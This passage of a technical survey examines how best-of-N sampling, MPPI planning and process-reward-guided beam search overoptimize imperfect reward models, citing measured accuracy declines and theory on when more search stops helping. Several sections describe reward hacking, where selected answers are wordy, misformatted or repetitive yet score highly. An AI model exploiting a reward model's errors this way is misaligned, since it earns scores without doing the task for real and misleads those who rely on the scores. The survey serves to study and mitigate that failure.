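The success rate peaks near 16 samples and is about seven points lower at 259. The function $m$ explains the early peak. An answer is most likely to be correct when its score is about 1.45 above the mean for correct answers, and about one answer in 19 scores higher than that. In a batch of more than about 20 answers, the highest-scoring answer is usually above this level. The success rate therefore starts to fall at around that batch size, long before incorrect answers are selected half the time.

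The same theory explains why a rise can look like a plateau. With a perfect checker, best-of-N fails only if every answer is incorrect, and when $p = 1/2$, the chance of this halves with each additional sample. With an imperfect reward model, the failure rate usually falls only as a power of $N$, and sometimes more slowly. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers each have a spread of 1 and their means are 1 apart, the failure rate is about 5% at 256 samples and still above 2% at 2,048. Fifty runs per setting would be too few to distinguish these two rates.

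A true plateau occurs when the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers balance. For normal scores, this requires the two distributions to be identical. Power-law tails only need to shrink at the same rate, because the share of correct answers among very high scores then settles at a constant. Heavy-tailed scores are not harmful in themselves, since best-of-N keeps improving if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

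### When a little more search stops helping

MPPI's strength depends on its temperature, and Bakshi and Bose derive an exact rule for when lowering the temperature helps. Write $\eta = 1/\lambda$ and let $p_\eta$ weight each plan in proportion to $q\,e^{\eta\hat J}$, as MPPI does. The expected true return of a plan drawn from these weights is $\mathbb{E}_q[J e^{\eta\hat J}]/\mathbb{E}_q[e^{\eta\hat J}]$. Writing $\langle\,\cdot\,\rangle$ for an average under the weights $p_\eta$, the quotient rule gives

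$$\frac{d\langle J\rangle}{d\eta} = \langle J\hat J\rangle - \langle J\rangle\langle\hat J\rangle,$$

which is the covariance of the true and learned returns.

The true return thus rises exactly when the learned and true returns are positively correlated under the current weights. The same calculation for the learned return gives its variance, which is never negative, so the learned return never falls as the planner searches harder.

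In the earlier example of plans A, B and C, the covariance is 1.22 with equal weights and 0.34 at $\lambda = 3$. It reaches zero at $\lambda \approx 1.9$, where the average true return peaks at 2.62. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the covariance is negative.

A similar rule holds for best-of-N. Its density over percentiles $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$, which is proportional to $e^{(N-1)\ln u}$. MPPI's weights have the same form, with $\eta$ in place of $N-1$ and the learned return in place of $\ln u$. More samples help exactly as long as the true reward is positively correlated with $\ln u$ among the answers that best-of-N selects at the current $N$.

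When search is very gentle, the current weights are almost equal. Bakshi and Bose show that the gain is then approximately $\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_J\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\rho$ is the on-proposal correlation and $\sigma_J$ is the spread of the true returns. An engineer can estimate $\rho$ from a sample of proposals and predict whether the first step of search will help. Predicting the turnover point requires true returns for the plans that a harder search would favour.

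The rule also covers only one round of planning and leaves out the effects of noise and of averaging plans. A robot replans at every step, and each action changes the states from which it plans next. Bakshi and Bose write the whole episode's gain over the base policy as a sum over steps of the selection gain, the loss from noise, the averaging term and a "horizon gap". The horizon gap is the difference between an action's effect on the rest of the episode and the planner's true gain over its short horizon. Because of this gap, a planner can select well at every step and still do worse than the base policy over the whole episode.

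### Guarantees against the worst possible errors

An engineer rarely knows how errors are distributed at the top of the score range, but Bakshi and Bose's limit on the shortfall, $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$, requires only the errors' standard deviation across the batch, $\sigma_e$. To derive it, let $w_i$ be the factor by which the planner multiplies plan $i$'s original weight of $1/N$, and let $e_i$ be the error in that plan's learned return. The learned gain exceeds the true gain by the batch average of $(w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit. No smaller limit is possible, because errors proportional to $w_i-1$ reach it.

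For a planner that executes the single best plan, the guaranteed true gain is therefore

$$\hat J_{\max} - \bar{\hat J} - \sigma_e\sqrt{N-1}.$$

If the learned returns are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and the average grows like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, far more slowly than the last term. The table below assumes that the errors have a tenth of the spread of the learned returns, and it measures all gains in standard deviations of the learned return.

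| True gain from picking the best plan | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed against any errors of this spread | 0.86 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.23 | −1.08 |
| Expected with independent normal errors | 1.02 | 1.75 | 2.32 | 2.80 | 3.41 |

The first row is a worst case and the second is a prediction, so the gain at 2,048 samples can still be large even though the guarantee is negative. A negative guarantee means that the error spread alone is no longer enough to rule out a loss. A fixed temperature keeps the guarantee from deteriorating this way. If learned returns are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the guarantee for MPPI at $\lambda = s$ settles at 0.87 because the distance moved also settles.

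Bakshi and Bose prove that no selection rule can guarantee a gain once the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the learned returns. When both returns are on a common scale, this means a search can guarantee a gain only if the on-proposal correlation is positive. They also bound the number of labels needed when rewards are linear in known features. That number grows in proportion to how much more the proposals vary than the labelled pairs, so a planner with wider noise needs more labels.

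### Regret and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a similar worst-case analysis for language models. They measure regret, which is the expected true reward of some better policy $\pi^\star$ minus that of the search. Their bound depends on $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's own answers, and on the coverage coefficient $C$, the average of $\pi^\star(y)/\pi(y)$ over answers $y$ from $\pi^\star$, where $\pi$ is the base model. $C$ is large if the base model rarely gives the answers that the better policy would give. If $\pi^\star$ gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model does, then $C = 1/p$.

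For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows as selection finds more of the reward model's errors. With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the terms balance at about 160 samples, where each is about 0.13. The best possible guarantee for any method is on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, about 0.04 here. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot always match this guarantee, even with the best choice of $N$, and they propose a more pessimistic selection rule that can.

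The bound falls and then rises with $N$, but it is not the curve of any single system, because the worst reward model is different at each sample count. An error of $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ on one answer in $N$ has a root-mean-square size of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this means overrating one answer in 256 by 0.16 at 256 samples, and one in 2,048 by 0.45 at 2,048 samples. A real reward model has one fixed set of errors, which may be close to the worst case at one sample count and harmless at all the others.

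Best-of-N does better under a stricter coverage condition. If $\pi^\star(y)/\pi(y)$ never exceeds $C_\infty$, a well-chosen $N$ reduces best-of-N's regret to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\infty}$, up to a logarithmic factor. On tasks with correct and incorrect answers, $C_\infty$ is also $1/p$, so best-of-N is close to optimal. For long, open-ended answers, $C_\infty$ can be extremely large even when $C$ is small.

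### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to how this analysis measures success. People usually train and test reward models on comparisons, so the size of the true reward may have no clear meaning. Doubling every learned score can change $\varepsilon$ greatly, yet best-of-N still picks the same answers. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, roughly the share of random answer pairs it puts in the wrong order.

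By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ matches the best guarantee any method can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier lower bound relied on rare answers with large differences in reward. These can change an average greatly but hardly affect a win rate, because a win counts the same whatever its margin.

Large batches are still dangerous under the new measure, because the possible loss from reward errors grows roughly like $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. A reward model that puts the worst 1% of answers at the top but ranks the rest perfectly orders 98% of random pairs correctly. Its $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is therefore about 0.02, and the possible loss becomes serious at around 50 samples. In the earlier example with a misleading top 1%, the success rate also dropped sharply between 16 and 64 samples.

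The two analyses are compatible because one measures win rate and the other measures expected reward. On tasks with only success and failure, these measures are equivalent up to a constant factor, and a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal by both. They diverge when the size of a loss matters. For example, a robot that usually does slightly better than its base policy but occasionally breaks something could have a high win rate and a low average return.

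## Best-of-N in language models: what has been measured

The shape of a real best-of-N curve depends on the reward model's errors on rare answers, so researchers have to sample a great many answers to measure it. They also need the true reward of each chosen answer. On maths and coding problems, a program can check whether the answer is correct. Open-ended requests allow no such check, so researchers usually substitute a larger reward model, called the gold reward model. They train smaller reward models on its preferences, use those to choose answers, and treat the gold score of each chosen answer as its true reward.

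### Answers judged by a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label about 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 samples. The gain in gold reward over a single sample followed a simple curve in the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

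$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The coefficient $a$ is the initial slope, and $b$ sets how fast the curve bends down. If the errors were independent and normal, as in the earlier theory, $b$ would be close to zero and the gain would keep growing. A clearly positive $b$ is therefore a sign that the reward model's errors get worse towards the top of its range.

The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The decline is extremely slow as the number of samples grows. If the peak is at a KL of 4, or about 148 samples, the gain reaches zero only at a KL of 16, or about 24 million samples. At 2,048 samples the search would still have 92% of its peak gain, so most experiments would show a plateau.

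Gao and colleagues proposed the curve from results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. It cannot hold for every $d$, because $R(d)$ falls without limit as $d$ grows and a real gold score does not. Larger reward models and more labelled pairs both raised the gold reward that search could reach, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from selection but was no more prone to overoptimisation.

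*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with newer models. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its small reward models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets contain 300 comparisons per prompt and range from two prompts (600 comparisons) to 1,000 prompts (300,000 comparisons). A square-root-logarithmic curve fits the results well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods.

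Human labels lack the perfect consistency that gold labels can have. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues, 2023), which simulated human feedback. With 25% label noise, about the rate at which real annotators disagree, best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples.

Random noise at that rate does not reverse people's preferences. If it flips a quarter of the labels, a 90 to 10 split between two answers becomes 70 to 30, so the better answer still wins most comparisons. A reward model could still learn the right order with unlimited data, but when data is limited, the weaker signal leaves larger errors that the search can find.

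Khalaf and colleagues varied both the label noise and the amount of training data. They took 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, each with 12,600 answers from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and used a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold model. They then trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either clean labels or 25% noise. They trained each combination from four random seeds, which gave 32 reward models, and each model scored about ten million answers.

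The gold reward sometimes rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, even with clean labels. This pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer training pairs. In other runs, the gold reward declined from the start. In some noisy runs with 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, it fell or stayed flat at low and moderate sample counts, then rose.

The immediate declines mean that when the reward model compares two random answers, the one it prefers has the lower gold reward on average. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a reward model trained on more data may appear earlier as N grows. But neither more data nor a 25% chance of a flipped label should make a reward model worse than choosing at random, so the cause remains unknown. The result is also hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data helps.

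### The gold reward is also an estimate

A gold reward model is itself learned and has its own errors, so these experiments measure how far one reward model departs from another. Using a gold model avoids the prohibitive cost of paying people to judge ten million answers, but the two models can share mistakes. If the gold model overrates long answers, the small model trained on its labels learns to overrate them too, and a search that finds longer answers then appears to be making progress.

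To estimate the size of this effect in a simple case, suppose the gold score is what people want plus an independent error, and the small model's score is the gold score plus another independent error. If what people want and the two errors are all normally distributed with the same spread, the small model's score has a correlation of 0.82 with the gold score but only 0.58 with what people want. The gain from search is proportional to the correlation, so the gain in gold score overstates the gain in what people want by 41%, with each measured in its own standard deviations. If the gold model's error had a heavy tail instead, the benefit to people could vanish while the gold score kept rising.

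The most extreme answers are also the hardest for the gold model to judge. An answer that outscores 12,599 others may look unlike anything in the human comparisons used to train the gold model. Using a language model as the judge instead does not solve the problem, because such judges have their own biases. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the order and length of the answers affect the verdict.

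Random label flips imitate human error poorly because they average out over many labels, while a shared human bias toward confident or wordy answers does not. A decline in gold reward is good evidence that search can exploit a reward model, but a steady rise is weaker evidence that people would like the results.

### Answers judged by correctness

A program that checks the final answer avoids this circularity. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time, accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that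 the verifier scored highly.

The turnover point was 16 samples in AlpacaFarm and 400 on GSM8K, a 25-fold difference in sample count but only about a 1.65-fold difference in √KL (1.35 and 2.23). The tasks, models and judges also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to label noise alone.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) instead found that accuracy levelled off after several hundred samples when a reward model or majority vote selected the answer. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept growing with the number of samples. It equals the accuracy that best-of-N would have with a perfect scorer.

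Suppose a language model solves a problem 1% of the time. The chance that a batch contains a correct answer is 63% with 100 samples and over 99.9% with 1,000. But the larger batch has only about ten correct answers, and one of them must score higher than all of the roughly 990 incorrect ones for best-of-N to choose a correct answer.

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports much steeper declines. It uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with sample counts from 1 to 512. The test problems come from GSM8K, MATH-500, which has harder maths problems than GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers a wide range of reasoning tasks.

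| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Share of the peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 10% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 90% |

The highest accuracy at any N is the best of ten noisy measurements, so it will be a little too high. That cannot explain the fall on GSM8K, where the margins of error are about one point or less. The fall on MATH-500 is less certain because it amounts to 15 problems out of 500, and the margins of error reflect only repeated sampling of answers, not the choice of test problems. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other small reward models, from the Skywork series.

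Some of the lost accuracy may be due more to format than to reasoning. Under the GSM8K prompt, the final number should follow a row of hash marks, and an answer in the wrong format can be marked wrong even if it contains the right number. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, step-by-step solution that reached the wrong number and left out the required ending. In the paper's other examples, wordy answers that don't follow the format also score highly.

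The 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard suggests the same. Many of the benchmark's tasks are multiple choice, so blind guessing would score far higher, and most of the chosen answers probably failed because of their format. This is still reward hacking. A one-line filter for badly formatted answers might remove much of it, but would not catch persuasive errors in reasoning.

### Ten thousand answers to each problem

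Yano and colleagues used six newer reward models to score the samples that Brown and colleagues had released. The data cover 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, the formal-proof benchmark MiniF2F and the programming benchmark CodeContests. For each sample count, Yano and colleagues drew a batch from the 10,000 answers, took the one the reward model scored highest, and averaged the result over 1,000 repetitions.

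Their tables give figures for four of the reward models, both over all the problems and over those on which they found reward hacking.

| Reward model | Problems | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 2,048 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | All | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| | With hacking | 15.8% | 16.3% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | All | 33.1% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
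| | With hacking | 25.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | All | 33.5% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| | With hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8 billion | All | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| | With hacking | 19.0% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy keeps rising up to 8,192 samples with all of these reward models. Much of the apparent levelling off comes from measuring the increase by number of samples instead of by distance, √KL. With the largest Skywork model, accuracy grows by 5.3 points per unit of √KL between 32 and 256 samples, and by 4.4 points per unit between 256 and 8,192. With the Allen Institute's model, the corresponding rates are 2.8 and 1.8.

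The rows for problems with hacking need more careful interpretation because these problems were chosen for their declining curves. A batch of 8,192 answers drawn without repeats from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's top-scoring answer 82% of the time. Accuracy in the last column therefore depends mostly on one answer per problem, and a problem tends to be placed in the hacking group if that answer is wrong. With a fresh pool of 10,000 answers, some of these problems would have a correct answer at the top. The sharp drop between 2,048 and 8,192 samples therefore probably overstates how fast accuracy would fall on new samples. The milder declines before that point are less affected.

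Yano and colleagues also compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers on each problem. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, their means and spreads would determine the shape of that problem's curve.

| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Share of problems | Curve that normal scores would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | 70.8% | Rises, then falls |
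| Correct answers | Correct answers | 18.1% | Rises throughout |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | 9.7% | Falls throughout |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | 1.4% | Falls, then recovers |

By this estimate, accuracy should eventually decline on four problems in five, yet average accuracy is still rising at 8,192 samples. This may be because many of the declines would begin only at larger sample counts, since the turnover formula gives very large sample counts when the two spreads are close.

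Spread is also a crude guide to the upper tail. On GSM8K with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, incorrect answers' scores had the larger spread under all six reward models, but they also had a longer tail at the low end than at the high end. Answers with very low scores widen the spread but are never selected. Normal curves also fitted the incorrect answers' scores badly. On MATH with the language model Pythia-12B, the incorrect answers' scores under the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model passed a test for normality on only 9% of problems, compared with 41% for correct answers. A spread estimated from all the answers can therefore predict a decline that does not occur.

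### What separates a decline from a plateau

The reward model makes a large difference even when everything else stays the same. On the same pool of answers, going from 32 to 8,192 samples raised scores by 6.0 points with one of the table's two 8-billion-parameter reward models and by 2.8 with the other. A third reward model, RAMO, showed reward hacking particularly often. Yano and colleagues had picked all six reward models from the top of RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for such models, so a high ranking there did not guarantee that a model would work well in a large search. The continued gains with the Skywork models suggest that the plateau of 2024 was partly due to the reward models of the time, though this comparison is loose because the averages cover different sets of problems.

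The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the same language model and reward model lost a tenth of their peak accuracy on GSM8K and nine tenths on BIG-Bench Hard. The paper's explanation is that a reward model relies on surface features such as length and layout when problems are much harder than those in its training data. Difficulty can also flatten the accuracy curve even if the reward model is not at fault. Hariri and colleagues note that extra samples change little when problems are too easy, and that the language model rarely produces a correct answer to select when they are too hard.

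A reward model that is safe to search with on one language model's answers may be unsafe on another's, because the model that writes the answers can change which ones score highest. On MATH, Yano and colleagues measured the length of the upper tail of the reward scores relative to the lower tail. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, this ratio was larger for incorrect answers than for correct ones under only one of the six reward models. The same was true under five of the six when the answers came from Pythia-12B, an older and much weaker model.

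Label noise adds errors to the reward model that more data would reduce. It makes a decline more likely, but a decline can happen without it. Some of Khalaf and colleagues' reward models led to declines even with noise-free gold labels, and Cobbe and colleagues' verifier led to one with labels from an automatic check of the final answer.

Average accuracy can also plateau because accuracy rises on some problems and falls on others. If it climbs from 50% to 90% on half of the problems and drops from 50% to 10% on the other half, the average stays at 50%. The Skywork results show a similar split. With the smallest of the three models, average accuracy rose by 4.7 points between 32 and 8,192 samples, while accuracy on the problems with hacking fell by 12.1 points. Someone whose questions resembled those problems could not have predicted the drop from the average.

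## Search over reasoning steps with a process reward model

Best-of-N scores an answer only after the language model has finished writing it, so a solution that goes wrong in its second line uses as much compute as a correct one. Search over reasoning steps tries to avoid this waste by scoring unfinished solutions and dropping those that score poorly.

The scores come from a process reward model (PRM), a learned reward for partial answers. Some PRMs estimate whether the latest step is correct, while value models estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from the current point. The two can disagree, since a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. Training labels come either from people who mark individual steps or from rollouts, in which a language model completes a partial solution several times and the label records how often it succeeds.

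The most common search of this kind is beam search:

1. Sample $K$ possible first steps.
2. Score them and keep the best $b$.
3. Continue each survivor in $K/b$ different ways, which gives $K$ longer partial solutions.
4. Repeat until the $b$ survivors are finished, then choose one of them.

With $K = 64$ and ten steps per solution, the search uses 640 scores, while best-of-64 uses 64. Monte Carlo tree search, another common method, can return to branches it left. It extends a promising branch, completes an answer from there, and credits the answer's score to every step that led to it.

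Searches like these can fail by pruning every correct path before it is finished, or by finishing a correct answer and then selecting a wrong one that scores higher. Best-of-N can fail only in the second way. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) similarly distinguishes a verifier's completeness errors, which reject correct steps, from its soundness errors, which accept wrong ones. Coverage doesn't depend on the final choice, so it reflects only the first failure, while the accuracy of the chosen answer reflects both.

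### How small errors accumulate

Suppose only one line of reasoning leads to the right answer, and each round of pruning keeps it 98% of the time. It survives ten rounds 82% of the time and thirty rounds only 55% of the time. Once it has been pruned, generating more candidates at later steps cannot bring it back. Real problems often have several correct paths, so losing one matters less, but if the PRM underrates an unusual method, the search may prune every path that uses it in the same round.

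Errors also build up in searches that sample each step with a probability proportional to its score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and every string without a c is correct. A perfect value model would score a and b equally. Suppose the learned one overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. The search then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In strings of 100 letters, the all-a string turns up about 105 times as often as it should, and the all-b string about 1/130 as often, although no single score is wrong by more than 10%.

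Every string in this example is still correct, so the search loses only variety. If a problem's correct answers consisted mostly of b's, the same drift would make them very hard to find.

### Where repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much coverage is lost to pruning. They ran beam search guided by either a value model or a step-correctness PRM, using the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. They compared its coverage with that of repeated sampling, which draws the same number of finished answers independently and prunes nothing.

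Guided search led when each method produced one answer. On GSM8K, search with the PRM led by more than 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 answers and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at 4 answers and led by roughly 20 points at 32. The table shows how the difference varied with problem difficulty on MATH when DeepSeekMath generated the answers.

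| Coverage of guided search minus repeated sampling (points) | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 answer | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 answers | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 answer | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 answers | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The comparison favors guided search, which generated eight candidates per step for every answer it finished, so its early lead partly reflects extra computation. At 32 answers, it had generated roughly as much text as 256 independent solutions but covered fewer problems than they did.

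Yu and colleagues also looked for the step where each failed search went wrong. They completed every partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the search had valid partial solutions at some step but discarded them all. The rest failed because the language model produced no valid candidate. Leaving Level 5 problems out of the training data increased the value model's deficit on them at 32 answers from 23.9 points to 32.8.

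A better-trained PRM might give better results, since Yu and colleagues found that this one's public training data was noisy and missing some labels. A method with higher coverage also won't necessarily have higher accuracy when a learned reward picks the final answer.

### Difficulty and the final choice

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had earlier measured the accuracy of the chosen answer on MATH, using the language model PaLM 2-S* and up to 256 samples. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them unaided. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. Its accuracy declined on the two easiest levels as the budget grew, but it stayed ahead of best-of-N on the next two. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

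Beam search chose some answers that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others that were only one or two steps long. The PRM had scored these answers highly, which is a form of reward hacking. Snell and colleagues argue that search adds little on easy problems, where it mainly amplifies the PRM's quirks, but can guide the model on harder problems to correct answers it would rarely write without search. Choosing the search method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-N while using a quarter as many samples. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on the language model and the PRM.

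Snell and colleagues found that search helped on fairly hard problems, whereas Yu and colleagues found that its disadvantage grew with difficulty. Both can be true because repeated sampling may produce a correct answer to a hard problem that the PRM then fails to choose, which raises coverage but not accuracy.

Newer results help separate the two failures. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with a small Qwen maths model and a PRM on five benchmarks, only one of which, MATH, resembled the PRM's training data. Choosing the answer with the highest product of step scores gave an average accuracy of 46.0%, below the 47.9% from a single sample with no search. A majority vote among the finished beams raised the average to 57.0%. Much of the loss therefore came from how the final answer was chosen, since the beams often still contained the right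 one. But a majority vote among 25 independent answers reached 56.2% with about a quarter less text.

Beam search guided by a value model reached 58.7% accuracy, beating the same search guided by step scores, and used 38% less text. This fits the idea that step scores reward safe steps that make no progress. In smaller tests, as the budget grew, beam search stayed competitive on MATH but got worse on olympiad problems and science questions.

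*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found no gain from tree search over best-of-N on 23 sets of maths problems. Best-of-8 solved 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant. A perfect scorer choosing among eight answers would have reached 79.8%, so best-of-8 lost about seven points by picking a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

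The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take this as evidence that the PRM is less reliable at early steps. But some of the drop is unavoidable. A promising start can still lead to a mistake later, so even a perfect value model would predict the outcome less well from an early step.

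### Searches that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a sampler that can undo its steps. It takes a random walk on the tree of all partial answers. From a partial answer $y_{1:h}$, it moves to an extension with weight equal to the language model's probability for the new step times the extension's score, or back to the previous step with weight equal to the current partial answer's score, $\hat V(y_{1:h})$. Half the time it stays where it is, which the mathematical analysis requires.

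VGB chooses among neighbouring branches in proportion to their weights. The branch that leads to $y_{1:h}$ has weight $\pi(y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})$, where $\pi$ is the language model's probability of writing that much of the answer. A random walk of this kind visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A finished answer $y$ has only one branch, so the walk visits it in proportion to $\pi(y)\,\hat V(y)$. This proportion doesn't depend on the scores of unfinished answers, so errors in those scores slow the search down but do not change which finished answers it favours in the long run.

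If every intermediate score is within a constant factor of its true value and the final score is exact, VGB's running time grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length. Rohatgi and colleagues say a small change would reduce this to the square. Backtracking thus addresses the pruning failure but not the selection failure, because VGB still favours a wrong answer with a high final score. When the final score is also learned, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that VGB gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, so another method must pick them out.

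The experiments so far are small. On a bracket-matching task, no setting of the rival methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a half-billion-parameter language model wrote tests for Python functions, VGB matched the desired spread of test lengths better than a sampler that could not backtrack, but it did no better on the spread of test types. These gains mostly required extra computation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to models that fill in text in any order. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts backtracking to continuous outputs. In its experiments, which also used exact final scores, larger intermediate errors made the search slower but hardly changed its accuracy, as predicted.

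### Verifiers that reason before scoring

Another response is to improve the scores themselves. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM, a verifier that writes out a check of each step before judging it. They trained it on 1,000 such checks, containing about 8,000 step labels, and used only checks whose verdicts agreed with human labels. They compared it with an ordinary PRM that used the same base model and about 712,000 labels.

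In beam search on 100 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat the ordinary PRM by about 5 points. Averaging four independent checks per solution added more than 5 points. A majority vote chose the final answer in these tests, so the gains came mainly from better pruning.

ThinkPRM also improved the final choice in best-of-N. On 86 questions in physics, a subject outside its training data, the ordinary PRM's accuracy dropped sharply at 32 samples and ThinkPRM finished 8 points ahead, or about seven questions.

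ThinkPRM uses extra computation to write out its checks, and its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes the best candidates hard to rank during search. After it judges one step incorrect, it is also more likely to reject the steps that follow, so one mistaken rejection can count against a correct path several times. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to estimate how reliable its scores are, and uses this estimate to decide when to stop and which uncertain path to continue.

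### When more computation provably helps

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the number of candidates a beam search should compare at each step. If correct candidates score $\Delta$ higher than wrong ones on average and the scores have normal noise of size $\sigma$, the limit is

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This gives about 8 candidates when the gap is twice the noise and 91 when it is three times the noise. In tests with three language models, widening the beam from one path to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points when a PRM scored the paths. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. Beams wider than four needed too much compute to test, so the experiments don't show at what width, if any, accuracy with the PRM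 starts to fall.

The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the search draws. If a fixed share is correct, equal normal noise cannot cause a decline at a single step, because a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct. So the losses with model confidence probably have another cause, such as fluent but wrong steps getting the highest scores.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that beam search can improve with more computation, but the search it studies uses a learned reward only for the final choice. The search prunes by the language model's own probabilities and ignores continuations that appear too rarely in the samples. The chance of pruning the best answer then shrinks exponentially as the search draws more samples at each step.

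The proof requires the best answer to be more probable than every alternative, by a fixed margin, at every length. This strong condition implies that always taking the model's most probable next step would find the best answer, so search is needed only because the method has to estimate those probabilities from samples. He and colleagues construct a case without this condition in which a beam of one path loses the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

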